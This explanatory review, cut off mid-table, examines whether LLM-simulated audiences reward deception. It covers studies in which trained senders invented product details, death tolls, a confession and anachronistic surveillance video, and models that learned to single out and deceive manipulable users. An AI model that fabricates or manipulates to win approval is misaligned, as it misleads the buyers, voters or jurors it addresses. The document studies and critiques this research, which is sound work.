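# Do LLM-simulated audiences reward deception that real people would detect or punish?

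## What is a simulated audience, and what would count as rewarding deception?

A simulated audience is a set of language-model instances, each answering as a particular person, whose choices stand in for those of real people. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue text, so it can write a plausible reply to almost any instruction, or prompt. If the prompt describes a shopper and includes two advertisements, the reply can give the shopper's opinion of both and name the product the shopper would buy. Simulated audiences are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than real ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) calls conventional market research invaluable but slow and expensive, and points to companies that already sell panels of synthetic respondents on demand. One of them, Simile, raised $100 million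 in February 2026.

Researchers also use simulated audiences to train and test other language models. One model, the sender, writes a sales pitch or a campaign speech. The audience, or receiver, responds, and researchers adjust the sender so that it wins approval more often. If the audience prefers pitches with invented details, the sender learns to invent details, whether or not real shoppers would believe them.

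### How the audience makes a choice

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for audiences of 20 simulated shoppers, voters or social media users. A model simulated each audience member by adopting a persona, which is a description of a person. The personas came from a dataset of short first-person biographies, some of them of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In a second version, El and Zou replaced the biographies with randomly drawn values for age, sex, education, urban or rural home, and income.

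The prompt instructed gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to answer exactly as the character would. The character was a shopper in an online store who had come across two products and would buy one of them. The model read the two pitches, wrote the shopper's thoughts about each and made a choice. Both pitches were for the same product, and the shopper could not leave without buying, so even a shopper who distrusted both pitches had to reward one of them.

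Other simulated respondents give ratings. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) asked models to answer as the respondents to three surveys about misinformation, two in the United States and one in South Korea. A prompt listed the person's demographics, attitudes, habits and circle of acquaintances, then presented a false claim, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and asked for a score from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate). A separate prompt asked how willing the person would be to share the claim. Here too the model could not abstain, because the instructions ruled out "unknown" as an answer.

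A simulated audience can also hold a conversation before it decides. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared two ways of simulating people who had chatted with four models and ranked them. In one, the simulated user read the person's four transcripts and ranked those. In the other, it received only the instructions the person had been given, such as to discuss something controversial, held its own conversations with all four models, and then ranked them. The first task is easier but requires existing human conversations, while the second is closer to how developers would use a simulated audience.

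### Judges and digital twins

An LLM judge also compares texts, but without playing a particular person. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints an influential judge prompt from a chat model benchmark that tells the model to act as "an impartial judge", to be as objective as possible, and to consider qualities including helpfulness, depth and accuracy. El and Zou's shopper prompt mentions none of these and asks only what the character would buy. A judge therefore fails at its task if it prefers a false answer, but a simulated shopper's preference for a false pitch may be accurate if the real shopper would share it. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) likewise treats persona simulation and improving judges as separate lines of research, although the two can be combined by giving each judge a persona.

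A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from the data of one real survey participant. Kinzinger and Hartmann contrast twins with coarser personas, which consist of a few demographic facts and represent a segment of the population. They built their twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per person for 2023 alone, and tested 500 of them on 183 questions whose answers they had held back. This check is possible because each twin's answers can be compared with those of a real person, whereas a persona has no such person behind it. The respondents in Choi and colleagues' study and in *PRISM-X* are twins in this sense, but El and Zou's are not.

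### From choices to training and scores

Training on feedback means changing a model so that it produces more of what an evaluator preferred. In the standard form, described in Lambert's book, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with a high predicted score. A simulated audience can replace the people. The simplest procedure is rejection sampling, which draws several messages from the sender, keeps the one that scores best, and trains the sender further on it. Lambert reports that successful uses have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. El and Zou drew two, kept the pitch that most of the 20 shoppers preferred, together with the reasoning the sender had written before it, and discarded the other. Their training minimises −log π(*m* | *a*), where *a* is the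 product description, *m* is the winning text, and π(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the sender writes *m* when it sees *a*. This makes the sender more likely to write the winning text next time.

That formula does not include the truth of *m*. El and Zou told their senders to stay true to the product description, but a pitch that departed from it still counted as a success if it won. A pitch also only has to beat the other one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. If both pitches contain an invented claim, training reinforces one of those claims.

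An outcome-only reward scores whether the sender persuaded the receiver and ignores how. Researchers have looked for richer signals, mostly because a single verdict at the end of a long exchange gives the sender little to learn from. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, measure the simulated receiver's state after every turn, using the internal probabilities of the model that plays the receiver. El and Zou tried a variant in which the sender also learns to predict the shoppers' written thoughts. Both methods give the sender more information about what persuaded the receiver, but neither checks honesty, because a false claim can persuade a receiver as well as a true one.

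The same choices can serve as an evaluation score. El and Zou report a win rate, the share of contests before the simulated audience that a trained sender wins against its untrained version, with 50% as a tie. Liu and colleagues report how often simulated receivers fully accept the sender's proposal, which was 52.5% of the time for their trained sender and 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also use one set of environments both to train persuaders and to evaluate them. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) lists other ways to score, including reward models and human experts. If the same simulated shoppers are used for training and evaluation and cannot recognise an invented detail, training on their choices will favour inventions, and the result will be scored as an improvement.

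### Three questions in one

Deception means creating a false belief in the receiver. That is hard to observe directly, so many measurements use a weaker criterion. For example, El and Zou's test for disinformation checks only whether a text contains figures that its source lacks. It therefore tests for fabrication, regardless of what the sender intends or what the reader ends up believing.

Whether simulated audiences reward deception involves three questions: whether a false claim raises approval among simulated respondents, whether it raises approval among people, and whether the rise is larger among simulated respondents than among people. Only a yes to the third shows a fault in the simulation. The invented figures below illustrate this. Each is the change in approval, in percentage points, when a writer adds one false claim to an otherwise identical message.

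| Simulated respondents | People | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | +6 | The lie pays with both, and the simulation is accurate |
| +6 | −4 | The simulation rewards a lie that people punish |
| −3 | −10 | The lie pays with neither, but the simulation punishes it too lightly |
| +2 | +6 | The simulation understates how well the lie works |

The problem in the first row is the reward rather than the simulation. A sender trained on those real shoppers would learn the same lie, so preventing it would require a different reward, not a more faithful audience.

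To tell the rows apart, an experiment must show the same pairs of messages to people and to simulated respondents, and vary only the false claim. If the messages also differ in length or warmth, a preference for one of them is weak evidence of the lie's effect. Choi and colleagues provide the statistical method for such a test. They pool human and simulated answers in one model, mark which are simulated, and estimate whether a factor has a different effect in the simulated group. They examine traits of the respondent, such as trust in science, but the same calculation would work for the presence of a false claim.

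### Why a lie can pay

Detection is recognizing that a claim is false or unsupported. A false claim can succeed because the receiver fails to detect it, even though the message or common knowledge contains the information needed to doubt it.

A careful receiver may also have no means of checking. Economists sort goods along these lines. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand; experience goods, such as wine, whose quality the buyer learns by consuming them; and credence goods, such as car repairs, where the buyer may never learn whether the work was necessary. A lie about a coat's colour fails in the shop, and a lie about a wine's taste fails at dinner. A simulated shopper never gets to dinner. It chooses on the basis of the text and then ceases to exist, so for this shopper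 every experience good is a credence good. In El and Zou's formal description the audience sees only the finished pitches, without the product description from which the sender worked. (The prompt that trains senders to predict the shoppers' thoughts does include that description, so the separation may not have been complete throughout.)

Finally, a lie can benefit the sender because the receiver suffers no later harm from believing it and does not punish the sender. Punishment here means any loss the sender suffers because someone detected the deception, such as a lost sale or vote, a poor rating or a damaged reputation. A receiver can detect a lie without punishing it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with people on tasks carried out with an AI agent, and found that after an agent's error the simulated users tend to change course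 quietly instead of objecting. The result for the sender is the same whether such a user missed the error or let it go. A designer can build some of the missing penalty into the simulation. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) added a reward term that penalizes the persuader when the receiver agrees and then retracts, and the trained persuader faced fewer and smaller retractions.

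Markets with real buyers do not always punish deception either. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers of a credence good, meaning one where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. The market became much more efficient when sellers were obliged to provide good enough quality. Letting buyers verify which quality they had received had a minor effect at best, and letting them recognise sellers from earlier rounds did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it made the market more efficient only when sellers were also under that obligation. Dulleck and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran in which reputation did improve the supply of experience goods, whose quality buyers learn after purchase. The contrast suggests that buyers discipline sellers best when they eventually find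 out what they bought, but the parallel with persuasion is loose because sellers in these games cheated through what they supplied and charged, and wrote no advertisements.

### The break-even rule

How much detection and punishment it takes to make lying unprofitable is a matter of simple arithmetic. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives open to them. For a sender the alternative is the honest message, so let its value be zero. A falsehood that goes undetected gains *g*, a detected one costs *c*, and detection has probability *q*. The expected value of the falsehood is then

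(1 − *q*)*g* − *qc*.

This is positive when *g* is greater than *q*(*g* + *c*), which means that deception pays when

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *c*).

Training that reinforces whatever does best on average will favour the falsehood under the same condition, even if the sender model calculates none of this.

Suppose that an honest pitch wins 50% of its contests. A false one wins 56% when the receiver misses the lie and 20% when the receiver catches it, so *g* is 6 points and *c* is 30. The threshold is 6/36, or one in six. If one receiver in ten catches the lie, the sender gains 2.4 points on average; if one in five does, the sender loses 1.2. Raising *q* hurts the sender more than raising *c* in the same proportion, because the sender also loses the gain each time a lie is caught. Similarly, Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction deters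 more than the size of the penalty does.

If an audience never detects lies (*q* = 0), a useful falsehood always earns the full *g*, however severe the penalty would have been. If the audience never punishes the lies it detects (*c* = 0), the expected value is (1 − *q*)*g*, so the audience still rewards the falsehood as long as anyone misses it.

In El and Zou's design, a shopper who spots a lie can choose the other pitch, so *c* need not be zero. But the penalty is capped. In an even contest, the sender can lose at most 50 points with each such shopper, and faces no refunds, bad reviews or lawsuits afterwards. Keeping only the majority's favourite weakens the penalty further. If 4 of 20 shoppers catch a lie and reject the pitch but the other 16 choose it, the pitch wins, and the basic form of training treats it the same as a unanimous favourite.

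Under this rule, a modest difference in detection could also make a lie that loses points among real people gain them in simulation. With the same illustrative values of *g* and *c*, if 5% of simulated shoppers catch the lie but 25% of real ones do, it gains 4.2 points in the simulation and loses 3 among people. El and Zou suggest that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might keep a model from learning to fabricate. They leave testing this to future work.

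## What do models learn when simulated audiences decide who wins?

Before El and Zou tested competing advertisements, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on the approval of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many responses and shifts towards those that earn the most reward, with the users' approval as the reward. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A model can therefore learn to deceive even if almost all of its audience resists deception, as long as it can tell which members are susceptible. El and Zou's senders could not target individuals in this way, because all 20 members of their audience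 read the same two texts.

### Competing pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product listings, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. All three tasks included the instruction to stay faithful to the source. The simulated voters and social media users faced much the same constraints as the shoppers. Voters had to choose between two campaign statements and could not abstain, while social media users had to like one of two posts and could not open the article behind them. The persona biographies all describe fictional film characters and came from *PRODIGy* (2023), whose creators collected them from fan sites and Wikipedia.

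El and Zou call the basic form of training, on the winning text alone, rejection fine-tuning. In text feedback, the variant in which the sender also predicts the audience's written thoughts, the quantity to minimise gains a second term:

−log π(*m* | *a*) − λ Σⱼ log π(*t*ⱼ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂).

The first term, for the source *a* and the winning text *m*, is the same as before. In the second term, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two competing texts, *t*ⱼ is the written reaction of audience member *j*, and λ is the weight of the prediction exercise. If shoppers keep praising pitches that name a material, the sender can lower the second term by learning to predict that praise. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

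Each trained sender then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the texts for problems by answering fixed questions about them, which El and Zou call probes. The disinformation probe checks speeches and posts for figures that the source lacks. The probe for sales pitches is broader and uses wording from American consumer protection law to check whether a pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice. Two further probes check for populist language in speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts.

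One of the products was a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. The listing did not mention the case's material, and neither did the untrained sender. After rejection fine-tuning, the sender wrote of "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it advertised a "soft and flexible silicone material". That is a sensible guess and may be correct, but nothing in the listing supported it. One of the news articles reported a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that had killed at least 78 people. The untrained sender gave no figure, the sender with rejection fine-tuning gave the correct one, and the sender with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died. These examples show how the senders' writing changed, but not whether the silicone claim or the higher death toll won any votes, because the texts also differ in other ways.

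### How much fabrication, and for what gain?

The table gives the share of texts that the probes flagged before and after training. The figure in brackets is the trained sender's win rate, in percentage points above 50%.

| Sender and problem | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
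| Qwen, disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.22% (+3.04) |
| Llama, disinformation in elections | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
| Qwen, disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
| Llama, disinformation on social media | – | down by 14.7% (+2.82) | down by 28.9% (+2.43) |

Flagged texts became more common in every row except the last, where Llama's posts won more often and contained fewer invented figures. Populist language and unsafe encouragement also increased for both models. El and Zou call this trade-off Moloch's bargain, after a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitions that end in a race to the bottom.

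El and Zou's abstract, which kept the same figures for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, pairs some gains with harms from different trained models, making the two look more closely connected than they were. For sales, the 6.3% increase comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama after text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained Qwen only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from Qwen after text feedback, which produced 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. When the sales and election figures are matched correctly, gains and harms still rise together in most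 cases, so the mismatch does not overturn the finding.

Relative percentages also make rare events look common. El and Zou averaged three runs of 1,024 pitches each, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 70 flagged pitches to 80, out of 3,072. In each of two runs, the trained and untrained senders both had 26 flagged pitches. Qwen's increase from 0.91% to 1.27% under text feedback is an increase from 28 flagged pitches to 39. Chance can easily produce differences of this size. Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence, because flagged posts rose from 51 to 147 and roughly tripled in every run.

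The probes add some uncertainty. El and Zou labelled 20 texts by hand for each probe, and for misrepresentation in sales their labels matched the probe's on 18. That is a reasonable check on the pitches the probe flagged, but the probe passed about 98% of all pitches, and the manual check covered only ten of the pitches it passed. If the probe missed a misrepresentation in one out of every hundred passed pitches, the true rate would be about a percentage point higher than the measured one, a larger difference than the third of a point by which training changed Llama's measured rate.

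The simulated audiences mostly rewarded something other than fabrication, although the senders also learned to fabricate somewhat more. After text feedback, Llama won 55.93% of its sales contests, and the probe flagged 2.60% of its pitches. Even if every flagged pitch had won when it would otherwise have had an even chance, those pitches would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate. More than three-quarters of Llama's gain over 50% must therefore have come from unflagged pitches. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts leaves about two-thirds of the gain to posts without invented figures.

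Rejection fine-tuning also raised the misrepresentation rate in Qwen's sales pitches by 57.1%, the largest relative increase in the sales task, but the trained sender was practically no better at winning than the untrained one. El and Zou acknowledge this case and Llama's social media posts as exceptions to the link between success and misalignment.

Changing the personas weakened the link further. When El and Zou replaced the film characters with random demographic profiles, training raised election win rates by more than before: 4.75 points on average for rejection fine-tuning and 6.00 for text feedback, compared with 3.29 and 3.96. Disinformation in the speeches had risen by an average of 25.4% with the film characters, but now did not change on average, so senders can learn to win over a simulated electorate without inventing more figures. On social media, only Qwen trained with text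 feedback still invented more figures (77.4% more), while the other three combinations of model and training method invented fewer. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average, and populist language by 19.3%. El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing and populism appeal to almost any audience, while rhetoric that involves disinformation may depend on the worldview and life experience found in the characters' biographies but not in demographic profiles.

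The audience may have rewarded style. El and Zou note that a simulated audience may prefer texts that match its own stylistic habits, and that text feedback could teach a sender those habits. They also trained the audience model, gpt-4o-mini, as a sender. Its sales gain of 8.08 points under rejection fine-tuning was larger than either of the other models achieved with the same film characters. This is consistent with the audience preferring its own style, although a more capable writer might also learn faster.

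### Forty people and 49 products

El and Zou also showed some of the pitches to 40 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant saw about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained sender and one from the untrained sender, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy the product. El and Zou excluded two people who failed attention checks, which left 925 choices covering 49 products. Participants chose the trained sender's description in 520 cases (56.2%), compared with 55.9% in simulation.

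The simulation succeeded here, since a sender that learned to please film characters played by gpt-4o-mini also pleased human readers, and by a similar margin. But the two figures are this close partly by luck. If all 925 choices are independent, as El and Zou assumed, the 95% confidence interval for people runs from about 53% to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger because choices by the same person, or about the same product, tend to resemble each other.

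The test provides very little evidence about deception. The sender gained 5.93 points in simulation, which identifies it as Llama after text feedback. The probe flagged 2.60% of that model's pitches, so a sample of 49 would contain one or two misrepresentations. Participants could have hated every one of them without noticeably changing the overall result. They also couldn't check the claims any better than the simulated shoppers could. They read two descriptions without the original listing, spent no money, and never received a product, so they couldn't discover, for example, that a watch case was made of the wrong material.

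The human test therefore leaves open whether real users would penalise fabrications. El and Zou also describe a future in which that question would matter less. If software agents do people's shopping, sales pitches will be addressed to language models, and a simulated customer will be a good model of the real one. Any preference simulated customers have for invented details would then affect real sales, whether or not people share it.

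### A prosecutor whose evidence nobody can check

It is often hard to tell which claims in an open-ended sales pitch have a basis. To avoid this problem, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) switched to courtroom games in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. The games come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and are based on criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Each game has a fixed list of evidence. The sender plays the prosecutor and sees the list. The receiver plays a juror, sees only a short description of the case, and states a probability of guilt after each of three rounds of argument. Any specific new fact that the prosecutor presents as evidence, such as a document, witness, date or quantity, counts as a fabrication if it is in neither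 the list nor the case description.

The reward was

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 *r*_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and *r*_f is a small bonus for using the required format. Apart from the bonus, this is an outcome-only reward equal to the juror's belief shift. Wei and colleagues trained two small senders, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the sender makes several attempts at the same case, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror in two versions. The neutral juror started at a probability of 0.5. The stubborn juror started at 0.1, and its instructions told it to demand overwhelming evidence and to discount rhetoric.

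Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. This juror started at 0.1, so it finished at about 0.96 on average. Over the same 100 steps, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The senders also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, one where a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advises a patient.

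One trial concerned a sailor whose bag of clothes had disappeared at the home of two men he had met in a public house. In the first round, the trained prosecutor mostly used the real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The stubborn juror moved to 0.45 and said it was hesitant because nobody had seen the theft or confessed. In the second round, the prosecutor produced a handwritten confession by one of the defendants and surveillance video from the public house. Neither was on the evidence list, and the historical records end in 1913, long before such video existed.

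The exchange suggests why the stubborn juror encouraged more fabrication than the neutral one. By the end of training, nearly every trial before the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% before the neutral juror. A receiver that demands decisive proof but cannot check it makes inventing that proof more rewarding. In the break-even rule, this juror's scepticism increases *g*, the gain from an undetected falsehood, and leaves *q*, the chance of detection, close to zero.

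Detection was especially unlikely because the juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true". The juror was also told to update its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A perfectly rational juror who accepted this would treat a written confession as close to conclusive. The large belief shifts are therefore weak evidence of gullibility, since distrusting the confession would have meant disobeying the instructions.

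The juror model could find fabrications under other conditions. Wei and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the auditor that counted them, and gave it the evidence list and detailed instructions for matching each claim against that list. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 11 misaligned strategies, although they saw the verdicts first, which may have raised the agreement. The detailed instructions were necessary, because a model simply asked to find fabricated evidence did not do so reliably. Even so, much of the difference in how well the juror and the auditor detected fabrications came from the information and task each was given.

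### Which tactics went with belief

More fabrication after training does not prove that the juror rewarded fabrication, as Qwen's sales pitches illustrate. Wei and colleagues examined the question more directly by asking which tactics accompanied high belief from the juror. They collected 8,800 trials with the stubborn juror and recorded which of 42 persuasion strategies the prosecutor used in each. Thirty-one of the strategies, such as logical appeal and expert endorsement, count as aligned, and the other 11 count as misaligned. Some prompts let the prosecutor choose its strategy, some listed all the permitted and forbidden ones, and others told it to use a particular one.

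A simple comparison would be misleading, because some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments. Wei and colleagues therefore calculated an adjusted correlation for each strategy *k*:

*r*ₖ = Corr(*x̃*ₖ, *ỹ*), where *ỹ* = *y* − α_c − β_g.

Here *y* is the juror's final probability of guilt, α_c is the part of it associated with the sender and prompt, and β_g is the part associated with the case. The variable *x*ₖ is 1 if the prosecutor used the strategy and 0 otherwise, and the same subtraction gives *x̃*ₖ. A positive result means that the juror tended to be more convinced in trials where the prosecutor used the strategy, after allowing for the case and the prompt.

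False information, misrepresentation of real evidence and belief coercion were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations. Belief coercion means dictating the juror's conclusion, for example by declaring that the probability of guilt now exceeds 90%. Training also increased these three strategies more than any other misaligned ones. Several legitimate strategies, including logical appeal and anchoring (setting an initial reference point), had positive correlations too. The reward did not distinguish legitimate strategies from misaligned ones, so training could reinforce whichever successful tactics the sender discovered most easily.

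This comes closer to measuring a reward for deception than anything in El and Zou's study, but it is still a correlation. A prosecutor who invents a confession may also write more forcefully, and the adjustment does not control for that. The prosecutor also chooses its later tactics after seeing the juror's reaction. In the theft trial, it invented the confession after a lukewarm response. If difficult jurors provoke more fabrication, the correlation could understate the effect of fabrication.

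The senders also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from the beginning, middle and end of training and asked senders from each stage whether the claims were true according to the record. The more training a sender had received, the more often it accepted a given set of false claims. Senders made more mistakes when they answered mid-trial than when they were given only the case and the question, so some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. The reward is the same for an honest mistake as for a lie if both convince the juror.

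Warning the sender did not prevent the problem either. In an assault case, a prosecutor that had been given a list of forbidden strategies wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented an invented letter. It dated the letter to 1 November 1849, "just one week before the assault", but the charge in the juror's own case description dated the assault to 3 November, two days later. A juror could therefore catch some fabrications by comparing dates, even without the evidence list. Wei and colleagues had more success with penalties for misaligned strategies, though these made the arguments somewhat less persuasive.

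### When lying did not pay

Other experiments with competing or rewarded models have produced weaker effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of GRPO. Deception rose by two percentage points when the reward favoured business results and fell by two when it favoured honesty. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, so the shorter run may have ended too early to show an effect. Still, the result suggests that an incentive to deceive does not always change a model quickly.

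More deception can also coincide with fewer wins. In the baseline contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bid against one another, either with explicit permission to deceive or without any mention of deception. In multi-turn contests, permission raised the density of deception among the stronger non-reasoning models from 0.36 to 0.62, while their win rate fell from 80% to 66%. Reasoning models had an even higher density of deception and won only 12% to 20% of the time. *Evolving Deception* suggests that moderate deception may work better than heavy deception, but permission may also have changed the bids in other ways that made them less convincing.

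The training experiments show that selection by a simulated audience can increase fabrication, even in senders told to be truthful. They do not show that people would have selected differently. El and Zou's human test compared whole pitches, almost all of which contained no flagged claims. Wei and colleagues had no human jurors, and they acknowledge that simulated receivers may not respond as people do. That concern is realistic, since *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind and whether it did. But poor overall agreement does not show whether people reward false claims less or more than models do. A comparison would need human jurors with the same transcripts and the same assurance that all the evidence was true. They might convict because of the written confession, or they might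 notice that a public house would not have had surveillance video before the First World War.

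## How well do simulated respondents reproduce people's answers in general?

Simulated respondents often differ from people on questions unrelated to deception, so findings about deception need to be compared with that baseline. For example, if simulated respondents overreact to every message, a strong reaction to a false one doesn't show that they are especially susceptible to deception. Models often predict fairly well which products or messages people will prefer. They are less reliable at estimating how many people hold an opinion and how groups differ, and they are poor at predicting what a particular person thinks.

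### The case for simulation

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the demographic backstories of real participants in the American National Election Study and had it answer in their place. This procedure became known as silicon sampling. It assumes that a model contains many distributions of text, corresponding to different groups of people, and that a suitable description can select among them. Argyle and colleagues call this assumption algorithmic fidelity. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), GPT-3's answers in that study had tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human answers. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely the leanings behind two sets of either-or answers are related, with 1 being perfect. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model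 can simulate a specific individual.

Survey experiments measure persuasion by how much a text changes people's answers. Researchers show different texts to randomly assigned groups, and the difference between the groups' average answers is the effect of the text. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 such experiments and calculated the same differences from the simulated answers. Across 476 effects, the predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

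The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for experiments whose results were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot simply have remembered them. Correlations were lower in 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many treatments at once), though comparable to those of expert forecasters. The model also overestimated effect sizes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that its estimates were about twice the size of the real effects.

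That exaggeration affects how to interpret experiments on deception. Suppose a false claim raises approval by 3 points among people and by 6 among simulated respondents. If honest claims also have twice their real effect, the sender has no more reason to lie to simulated respondents than to people. To show that simulated audiences are especially susceptible to deception, an experiment must find that they exaggerate the effect of false claims more than that of honest ones.

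Accurately predicting how people will respond can itself be dangerous. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such content could still help someone choose the most harmful message from an existing set.

### What "90% of human reliability" measures

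The best-known commercial result comes from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 participants in the United States each read about one proposed personal care product and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered as consumers with the same demographics.

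When Maier and colleagues asked models for a numerical rating, the models nearly always chose 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers therefore asked the models for a short written answer instead. A separate model converted this answer and five reference statements, one for each rating, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The closer the answer was to a reference statement, the more probability that rating received. With GPT-4o, this method produced a much more realistic spread of ratings and reached 90% of what the paper calls human test–retest reliability.

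The 90% is a ratio of two correlations. The first measures how closely the products' average ratings in the simulation follow their average ratings among people. Even a second group of people would not reproduce those averages exactly, because the products were almost equally popular and each survey had only 150 to 400 participants. To estimate how well a second group would do, Maier and colleagues split the participants in every survey into random halves 2,000 times and correlated the averages of the two halves. The result, which they call correlation attainment, is

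ρ = (average correlation of simulation with people) / (average correlation of people with people).

If the two halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.8, for example, an attainment of 90% would mean that the simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with people. It would not mean that 90% of simulated shoppers answered as their human counterparts did, or that the simulation put 90% of product pairs in the right order. Attainment can also exceed 100%, because both human halves contain random noise. A simulation that reproduced every product's true average would have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with one half, which is an attainment of 112%.

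The simulated shoppers still outperformed a conventional statistical model, which was trained on half of the surveys and reached only 65% on the other half, compared with 88% for the simulation. But Maier and colleagues had adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They also think it succeeded partly because the models' training data contained many discussions of such products. Simulated respondents have done badly in other consumer research. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, found errors averaging 19.8 percentage points on questions about coffee, and the simulated respondents greatly overstated people's coffee consumption and brand purchases.

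### Three measures of agreement

These results use different measures of agreement, and each can miss some differences between simulated and real answers. In the table, *x* stands for people's answers and *y* for simulated ones. The index *i* refers to a person and *j* to an item, such as a question or a message. A bar marks an average over people.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
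| Agreement of averages | The difference between *x̄*ⱼ and *ȳ*ⱼ | Opposite errors that cancel out, or too little variety in the answers |
| Correlation across items | The correlation of *x̄*ⱼ with *ȳ*ⱼ over all items | Ratings that are all too high, or effects that are all too large |
| Match for each individual | The correlation of *x*ᵢⱼ with *y*ᵢⱼ over people, or the share of identical answers | An error that most simulated respondents share |

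A panel can do well on all three and still rank two messages wrongly. The hypothetical ratings below are for four pitches for the same product. Pitch D is the same as pitch C except for one fabricated detail.

| Pitch | People | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C, honest | 4.3 | 4.1 |
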